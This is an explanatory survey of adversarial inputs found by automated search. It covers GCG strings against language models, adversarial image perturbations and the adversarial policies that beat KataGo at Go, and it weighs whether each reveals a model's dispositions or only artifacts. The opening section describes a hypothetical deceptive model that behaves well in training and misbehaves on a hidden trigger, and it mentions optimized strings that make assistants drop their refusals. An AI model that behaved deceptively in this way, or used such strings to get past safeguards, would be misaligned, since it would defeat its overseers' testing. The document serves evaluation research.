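# Adversarial strings found by automated search: do they show what a model is disposed to do, or only quirks of its input space?

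## Inputs found by search, and what they might show

An adversarial string is text that a computer program assembles, by calculation and trial, to push a language model towards a particular output. Many such strings look like noise to a human reader, but their effects on a model are definite and repeatable. Some make a chat assistant drop its refusals, and others make it recite a sentence that a researcher picked beforehand. The strings matter for security because anyone can paste one into a chat window. When a search finds a string that makes a model misbehave, the result may reflect the model's own tendencies or only a flaw in how the model handles strange text.

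### How a search builds an input

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program builds the answer by picking one, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, put the vocabulary of the Llama models at 30,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 10^89 prompts of twenty tokens each, so testers who write prompts by hand can try only a tiny fraction of them.

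The model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into probabilities. During training, a program computes a gradient, which gives how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the model's error on example text, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Developers of chat models then add safety training, which teaches the model, among other things, to decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal.

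Gradients can also be used to search for inputs. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute how the probability of a wanted output would change with each token of the prompt. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient is only a guide to which swaps are worth trying, so the program then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a widely used method of this kind. If the wanted output consists of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the program looks for prompt tokens p₁ to pₙ that minimize −log P(t₁, …, tₘ | p₁, …, pₙ), which means making the output as probable as possible. The result is called an optimized input, and also a gibberish string if it reads as nonsense.

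Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, give a harmless example. Their target was the sentence "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." They started from a row of twenty exclamation marks, ran GCG against a small Llama 2 chat model, and arrived at this:

`:::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in}}{\) Minnesota edit{{ Unity Jiri:[texte`

The model answered with the target sentence, word for word, and went on to describe the avenue's importance for the city's traffic.

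### Why clean test results leave a gap

People who worry about what goals a model has acquired are interested in such inputs because ordinary testing covers so little. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that grew out of research at OpenAI, describes the failure they fear: a model performs well throughout training, yet some input exists on which it behaves unacceptably. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does achieving nothing of interest. The essay's starkest case is a hypothetical deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it can behave otherwise later. Such a model could wait until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. Testers could not write that prompt without first factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors one day, and the model would then encounter them in use.

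The essay also considers a simpler case, in which a model misbehaves at random with some fixed but unknown probability. If every value of that probability is equally likely at the outset, and the model has passed n trials without fault, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After a thousand clean tests, that chance is about one half over the next thousand uses and 99.9% over the next million. The starting assumption is harsh, and evaluators usually know more than it allows, but models do get far more use than testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

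Automated search finds inputs that no tester would think of, including some that no user would ever send. Even a model with no disposition to cause harm may fail on those.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a model that must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a model with even a slight preference for red will choose wrongly, although it can count. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference for red will make it choose wrongly.

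Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a hidden quantity to be estimated from many such choices. In its simplest form, a propensity is how often a model shows a behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. The same model will score differently on a different mix of questions, which they see as a weakness in many existing tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines whether models would misuse dangerous tools under pressure, reports that propensity and capability are largely decoupled, so evaluators cannot infer propensity from capability.

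An optimized input proves that a model has the capability to produce a particular output when given that string. By itself, it is almost no evidence of propensity, because the search picked the string from an astronomical number of others for producing that output. A disposition is broader than a capability or a propensity. It is what a model tends to do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred, and philosophers disagree about how to analyse it. The hypothetical model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 has a disposition to misbehave, although its measured propensity would be zero in any test.

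### A goal, a learned regularity or an artifact

If a search finds a string with a troubling effect, one explanation is that the model has a goal, meaning a disposition to bring about a certain outcome by different means in different situations. Suppose a string led a coding agent to hide a security flaw in a program, and the agent found another way to weaken the program after a reviewer removed the flaw. A goal would then be a reasonable guess. A single output cannot support that guess, because it involves only one situation and one means.

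The Hennepin Avenue string points to a learned regularity, a pattern that the model took from its training data or format and applies beyond it. The string contains "Road" and "Minnesota", which fit the topic, but it opens with "wiki", which appears nowhere in the target sentence. Cherepanova and Zou repeatedly found "wiki" and "Wikipedia" in strings that they had optimized for sentences from Wikipedia, probably because the model had seen a great deal of Wikipedia in training and associates such tokens with encyclopedic prose. This association is real and could shape the model's answers to other inputs, but it isn't directed at any goal. Evidence that a string is more than a glitch is therefore not enough to show that the model has a goal.

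Some researchers look for regularities on purpose. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) searches for the strings that reward models (models that score answers when developers train a chat assistant) rate highest and lowest. The paper compares these strings to the exaggerated images researchers use to study vision networks, and treats the strings as clues to the features that drive the scores.

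The remaining possibility is that the effect is an artifact, meaning that it depends on one model's particular weights or on the search method and is weak evidence about other inputs. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found artifacts of the search method. They optimized ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and then deleted tokens one by one. In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output. The search had to fill ten positions, and it filled some of them with padding. A single string can therefore be part artifact and part learned regularity.

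Quirks in a model's input space are compatible with good aims. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that a system may be aligned, pursuing what its developers intend, and still be open to exploitation, which need not make it dangerous. The greater concern in the paper is weaknesses in the helper systems that developers use to align the main one, since the main system could learn to exploit them.

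### Six tests

Six experimental tests help to tell these explanations apart, though none of them can do so alone.

Test 1 is transfer, in which a researcher takes an input that a search optimized on one model or task and tries it on another. If it works there too, the cause is probably something the models share, such as a regularity in common training data. If it fails, an artifact of the first model's weights becomes a more likely explanation. Results are often mixed. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reports a trial with 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce a toxic phrase. On the larger GPT-3, 4% of them produced the identical phrase, half produced the same first token, and 21% produced something toxic. Transfer can also depend on direction. In *RLPrompt* (2022), a study of odd-looking prompts for useful tasks, prompts from small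 models did as well or better on larger ones, while prompts from large models did much worse on small ones. Neither success nor failure shows whether a model has a goal, because models can share a quirk as easily as a goal, and a single training run might give one model a goal that no other model has.

In test 2, the researcher deletes, replaces or reorders a few tokens. If the effect survives, the model is probably responding to a broader feature that other inputs may share. If it vanishes, that suggests the string is an isolated point in the input space, and so an artifact. Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting or replacing one token broke over 70% of their working strings. But when Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements in every position, 76% of the tokens left after pruning had at least one substitute that kept the output unchanged, although the last token hardly ever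 did. They saw similar effects in ordinary prompts, so fragility is little evidence of an artifact until someone has tested ordinary text with the same edits. Fragility also doesn't rule out a real disposition, because a trigger can work like a password. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, changing one digit stops it from working but leaves the disposition unchanged.

Test 3 concerns whether the optimized input acts through the same internal machinery as ordinary prompts. Shared machinery suggests that the string engages something the model relies on elsewhere, while separate machinery suggests either an artifact or a special-purpose mechanism. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers that could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using the model's internal activations. They then switched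 off the activations that differed most between the two. Contrary to their expectation, in most layers this disturbed the natural prompts about as much as the optimized ones. An optimized prompt can evidently produce distinctive activations without depending on separate machinery, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest they tried. Even a clear result would leave open what the machinery is for, since goals and habits may well run through the same parts of a network.

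In test 4, researchers train a model to respond to a planted trigger with a hidden behaviour, so the right answer is known in advance. A search then has to recover the trigger, or at least the behaviour, without being told either. Success shows that searches can uncover real dispositions. If the search instead returns unrelated strings that force the same behaviour, a similar find on an ordinary model deserves less trust. The test cannot establish that a planted behaviour resembles one that arose by itself in training. A search that finds nothing also proves little, because the trigger could be something a token-swapping program has no realistic chance of finding, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

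Test 5 compares the forced output with an arbitrary one. If a short search can make a model say almost anything, then making it utter a threat is no evidence that it is disposed to make threats. Bhargava and colleagues measured how close models come to this. They put up to ten optimized tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and tried to make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They succeeded 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually followed in the article. When it could come from anywhere in the model's ranking, including the unlikely end, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, which is a lower bound because a search can miss inputs that exist. If an output takes less effort to force than comparable ones, that is weak evidence that the model already leans towards it. Otherwise, the test gives no such evidence. The outputs compared must be similarly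 fluent, because Cherepanova and Zou could force random strings of tokens in fewer than 3% of attempts, and against that baseline any fluent sentence would seem to reflect a disposition. Even a fair comparison measures only how easily an output can be forced, and a phrase may be easy to force just because it appeared often in the training data.

Test 6 checks whether ordinary prompts produce the same behaviour, and how often. If they do, the result reflects a propensity, and the optimized string was only a quicker way to elicit it. If they do not, the result may be an artifact, or it may be a disposition that ordinary prompts fail to trigger. Jones and colleagues measure frequency by elicitation probability, the share of a model's answers to one query that show the behaviour. Even if this probability is only one in 10,000 for each query, answering 10,000 queries once each gives a 63% chance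 of at least one instance. Jones and colleagues also found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample rise predictably as the sample grows. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Such forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, so they miss rare triggers outside that range. Frequency also cannot show whether a behaviour comes from a goal or a learned regularity, since a model that often repeats a popular falsehood may simply have picked it up from its training text.

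## Image perturbations that other classifiers can learn from

Researchers debated whether optimized inputs are quirks or learned regularities in images before they asked the same question about text. An image classifier is a network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as cat or truck. Pixel values vary smoothly, unlike tokens, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly, shifting all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes a wrong label more probable. After some repetitions, the classifier may label a photograph of a dog as a plane, although a person notices no change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation.

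Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial perturbations alter patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label in ordinary photographs. They use "bug" to mean roughly an artifact and "feature" to mean a kind of learned regularity. Most early explanations had instead treated adversarial examples as flaws. Some blamed overfitting, in which a network memorizes accidents of its training set, and others blamed the huge number of directions in which an image can change. If those explanations were right, better training might remove the problem.

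The claim drew enough doubt that Distill, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to test it and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as skeptics and independently reproduced the central experiment.

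### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an image looks could be one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that an attacker may make, out of an allowed set Δ(x):

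E[inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the robustness condition for any γ ≥ 0. It helps the classifier label ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature misleads the classifier.

As a toy example, suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is easy to see and equals y in 90% of images and −y in the rest. The second, x₂, is faint and equals 0.1y in 95% of images and −0.1y in the rest. Scaling them gives the features f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 10x₂. Their usefulness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the faint feature is the better predictor.

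Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a linear feature's robust usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus the most the attacker can change the feature's value. The visible feature, f₁, is robust because its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The faint feature, f₂, magnifies every change tenfold, so its robust usefulness is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and it is not robust.

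Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a classifier from using f₂. A simple training rule weights each feature by its correlation with the label, giving the score 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂. The classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A typical image of class +1 is (1, 0.1), which scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If the attacker lowers both numbers by 0.2, the image becomes (0.8, −0.1) and the score becomes 0.64 − 0.9 = −0.26, so the answer changes to −1. The visible number still clearly indicates +1. The classifier made the mistake because it relied on f₂, the feature most correlated with the label in its training data.

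### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real classifiers work like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class and took 100 gradient steps to push the classifier's answer towards it. They kept the perturbation so small that, spread evenly over the image, it would change each pixel value by less than 1% of its range. They then replaced the correct label with the target class. To a person, the resulting collection would simply look mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

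The experiment used two ways of choosing the target label. In the random version, the visible content of an image carries almost no information about its new label. In the deterministic version, the target is always the next class in the list, so every bird is labelled a cat and every deer a dog. The visible content is then misleading, because a classifier that learned from it would call birds cats.

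The new classifier labelled 63.3% of the untouched test images correctly after random relabelling and 43.7% after deterministic relabelling. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original collection gave 95.3%. On a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, the results were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for the original labels.

The toy example shows how a classifier can learn correct answers from wrong labels. If we swap every label and move both numbers by 0.2 towards the new one, the correlation of f₁ with the new label becomes −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and that of f₂ becomes −0.9 + 2 = 1.1. The same training rule now gives the score −0.6f₁ + 1.1f₂. On the untouched image (1, 0.1), the score is 0.5, which is the right answer. The classifier has learned the visible feature f₁ backwards, but the faint feature f₂ outweighs it.

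This result is hard to explain if the perturbations are pure artifacts. A perturbation that exploited an accident of the first network's weights would predict the labels in the altered collection but not in ordinary photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a classifier trained on such perturbations would not generalize to real images. In the deterministic version it should do worse than chance, because the only thing it could learn that applies to real photographs is to label birds as cats.

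Ilyas and colleagues got that outcome in a control experiment, which repeated the procedure with perturbations made against an adversarially trained classifier. That classifier had been trained on perturbed images with correct labels, so it relied less on non-robust features. The new classifier labelled only 5.8% of the untouched images correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. With perturbations made against the standard classifier, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

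The same account explains why adversarial examples often transfer between networks (test 1). Networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the deterministically relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network worked most often on the designs that learned most from these images.

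### Two other explanations for the result

The perturbations may contain faint traces of visible, robust features, and the new classifier may be learning from those. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% on untouched images after random relabelling, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. After deterministic relabelling it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% result from deterministic relabelling is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

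The other explanation is distillation, in which one network learns from another network's answers. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, unperturbed and with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, and that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations.

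Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network could learn that association from the mistake. That association is a feature, and it must be useful on real photographs, or the second network would not score well on them. Wallace's experiment shows that networks can learn from wrong labels without adversarial examples, but it gives no reason to think that the perturbations are artifacts.

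### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples with no useful feature in them. He reasoned that a standard attack picks up real features along the way. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, for instance, so an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks of the same design and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network while the other ten still gave the right answer. If L is the error of a network on a given label, f the target network and f₁ to f₁₀ the others, the search minimizes

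L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack with the same limit on pixel changes fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment. A network trained on his images scored 2.5% on the true labels and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, as one would expect if it had learned only from the visible content.

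His figures for the standard attack also qualify the original result. The network trained on those images gave the true label 23.7% of the time, well above chance, but gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time. When the attack instead limited the total change across the image, the true label became more common, at 33.2% against 27.3% for the shifted label. How much a new network relies on non-robust features rather than visible ones evidently depends on details of the attack.

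Nakkiran also showed how a weakness can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. He generated images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple rule can tell black images from white ones even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. He trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost all test images. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust, so fitting the mislabelled images had caused the weakness.

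Nakkiran relied on an informal idea of a fragile pattern because he considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty, since every data distribution has such features. Goh found that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can also meet the definition, even though the useful part isn't fragile. The relabelling experiment is less vulnerable to this problem, because a perturbation would flip only the useless part of such a mixture. A new classifier would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on real images.

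The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had meant to claim only that fixing the bugs would leave the adversarial examples that come from features, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, since the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones that other classifiers learned nothing from. Each side had shown that one kind of adversarial example exists, but neither had measured how common that kind is.

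### Features for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They compared ordinary labelled training with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered versions of the same image;
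- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

The researchers used another recipe from Ilyas and colleagues to build image collections meant to contain only the robust or only the non-robust features of a classifier trained on labels. They trained a network on each collection with each of the four methods, fitted a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieves with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues had looked only at labelled training, where the two kinds seemed about equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823.

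Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between different network designs trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They compare these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate them with a label.

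The comparison is only partly apt, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary photographs. Non-robust features must be present in them, since the relabelling experiment measured success on ordinary photographs. The boundary between training methods is also less sharp than it looks from the headline numbers. When Li and colleagues attacked with the full contrastive objective, accuracy on the labelling task fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%, but it fell to 33.20% when they stripped that objective down to its core. Their findings still limit what transfer can show. If an optimized input works on several models all trained the same way, the regularity behind it may matter only for that way of training.

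### Sorting the examples

A way to estimate how common each kind is came with Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They define adversarial bugs as adversarial examples that do not rely on adding or removing non-robust features. To identify them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs. The measure is

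JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / r

where x is the original image, x′ the perturbed one and f̃ the averaged output. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor r is the average distance between two untouched images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A value near 1 means that the copies respond to the perturbation as they would to a real change of class. A value near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

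The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a second image collection. Perturbation size is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 255 steps.

| Perturbation size | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, standard training | SVHN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
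| 3 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, most successes at the smallest size look like bugs, and almost none do at size 8. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need less perturbation than features do, and that gradient attacks tend to use features rather than bugs once the perturbation is large enough to alter them. The 64.3% figure describes only a minority of attempts, because the network still classified 66.5% of images correctly under that attack. It also depends on the cutoff, since only 23.1% of the successes had a value below 0.01.

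The measure assumes that copies of a network trained the same way agree because they have found the same patterns in the data. They might also agree because their shared design gives them the same flaw, and the measure would then count a bug as a feature. Crawford and colleagues concede that the assumption probably fails for some designs and datasets, especially where results vary a lot between training runs.

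Two further experiments suggest the distinction is still real. One is a version of test 2, small edits. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial images with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes they had used in training. Images from a standard attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made by Nakkiran's method. Of the images made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% went back to the correct label.

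The other experiment trained the network with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights at which small changes to the weights barely raise the error. On CIFAR-10 this cut the share of likely bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% at size 1, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at size 3. The average perturbation needed to alter features the copies shared stayed at about 3 steps on the 255-step scale, while adversarial training raised it to about 13. This is good evidence that the bugs and the fragility of the features have different causes, since sharpness-aware minimization reduced only the bugs.

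Researchers therefore can't tell from an adversarial image alone which weakness it exploits. The same attack on the same network can produce mostly bugs or almost none, depending on how much it is allowed to change the image. Crawford and colleagues suspect that there is no sharp line between bugs and features, so one perturbation may draw on both. Researchers have to check each case, for example by testing the image on newly trained networks or editing it slightly. The later claim that unnatural text is a feature for language models needs the same caution, since one string may contain a pattern that many models share while another works only on the model it was optimized for.

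## Strange play that beats superhuman Go programs

It is hard to say what an image classifier has got wrong, because people cannot see the patterns that perturbations alter, but in the board game Go a person can replay the game and point to the losing move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used an automated search to find ways of beating KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Their best attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of any human, although novices could beat the attacker.

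Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Training an attacker against a frozen program

The main outputs of KataGo's neural network are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Before moving, KataGo normally runs a tree search, which looks ahead through likely replies and averages the network's estimates over the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play).

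Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a second, much smaller network to beat it. They call this network the adversary and KataGo the victim. The adversary started from random weights, could make only legal moves, and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Untrained, it would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played weak versions saved early in KataGo's training. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

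The adversary had what the researchers call gray-box access. It could run any position through KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the weights or compute gradients. It used this access when looking ahead. At its own turns, its search explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after c, and π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. S and S(c) count the positions examined so far from the current position and after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has hardly examined. At KataGo's turns, the search draws a move from KataGo's own network, so the adversary plans against the opponent it faces. Training produces a strategy that responds to KataGo's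 moves, whereas an attack on an image classifier produces one altered picture.

### Winning when KataGo passes

Training the first successful adversary took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through areas that KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rules used, KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains the adversary's stones.

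The win looks like a technicality because human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under versions of these rules at least as often as under any others, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo's own estimates were also wrong. In a sample of 250 games, its estimated chance of winning after its last move was above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games.

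However, much of this attack looks like an artifact of one network playing without search. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the work, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with near-superhuman search. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with settings closer to match play, the attack no longer worked at 32 visits or more. The attack also became more specialized as training went on, and its win rate against an older KataGo network fell to about 22%.

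### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new adversary, trained for 2,223 GPU-days (about 14% of KataGo's training compute), found a different strategy. It places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a ring. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary started the inner group at move 20, began the encirclement at move 74 and closed the last escape at move 189. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have saved the ring. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

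This adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search improves KataGo's play. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and went back to the last position in each from which it could have won. With 1,600 visits it had chosen the wrong move in all ten, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The fully trained adversary's play led to harder positions, and in five of them even a billion visits did not produce the right move.

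David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network passes information along a group from stone to stone and cannot detect when the information has returned to the start. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring (test 2) by building pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but kept the best moves the same and barely changed the score. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. Inside the network (test 3), a few sets of activations in the 26th layer differed sharply between the two positions. The same activations had changed in a later KataGo trained on ring positions, and they showed no unusual difference when a stone was moved in an already broken ring. The experiment links the mistake to a feature that a person can name, the ring, but it doesn't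 confirm Wu's explanation, because these activations may only carry forward an error made in earlier layers.

Strange play alone is usually not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted strategies, such as playing at random, filling in the edges or mirroring KataGo's moves. The best of them won 45% of games when the unpatched network played black without search, but none worked well once KataGo used four or more visits.

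### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the ring adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs (test 1). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its low win rates probably understate how far the programs share the weakness.

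Human players provided better evidence. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the online Go server KGS. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used the attack against several programs. A person can learn an idea from game records, but not thousands of exact responses tuned to one network's weights, so Pelrine's wins make it very unlikely that the ring attack is an artifact.

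The adversary is weak against ordinary opponents. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on KGS and earned about the rank of a novice. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, notes that the adversary predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo without search. A better model of him might have helped it somewhat, but a generally strong player would not have needed one to beat a novice.

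Ordinary games had rarely exposed the weakness (test 6), because rings are very uncommon in normal play. Although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited it this way.

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 of its games against the updated program with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

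Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In the other, they used a different type of network. The table gives the win rate of the strongest ring adversary trained against each program.

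| Program attacked | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence for longer | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% |

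The 47% and 75% figures come from different adversaries, so the rise doesn't mean that longer training made KataGo weaker against rings. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been trained on. For instance, the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 3% against the May 2024 version. But Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that won 75% against the May 2024 version, using about 9% of the compute that had gone into KataGo.

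They also found an attack without a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from capturing one back. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. After the developers added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games.

The nine rounds gave partial protection. A new adversary, not used in those rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The hardened version was also weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them when both used 4,096 visits.

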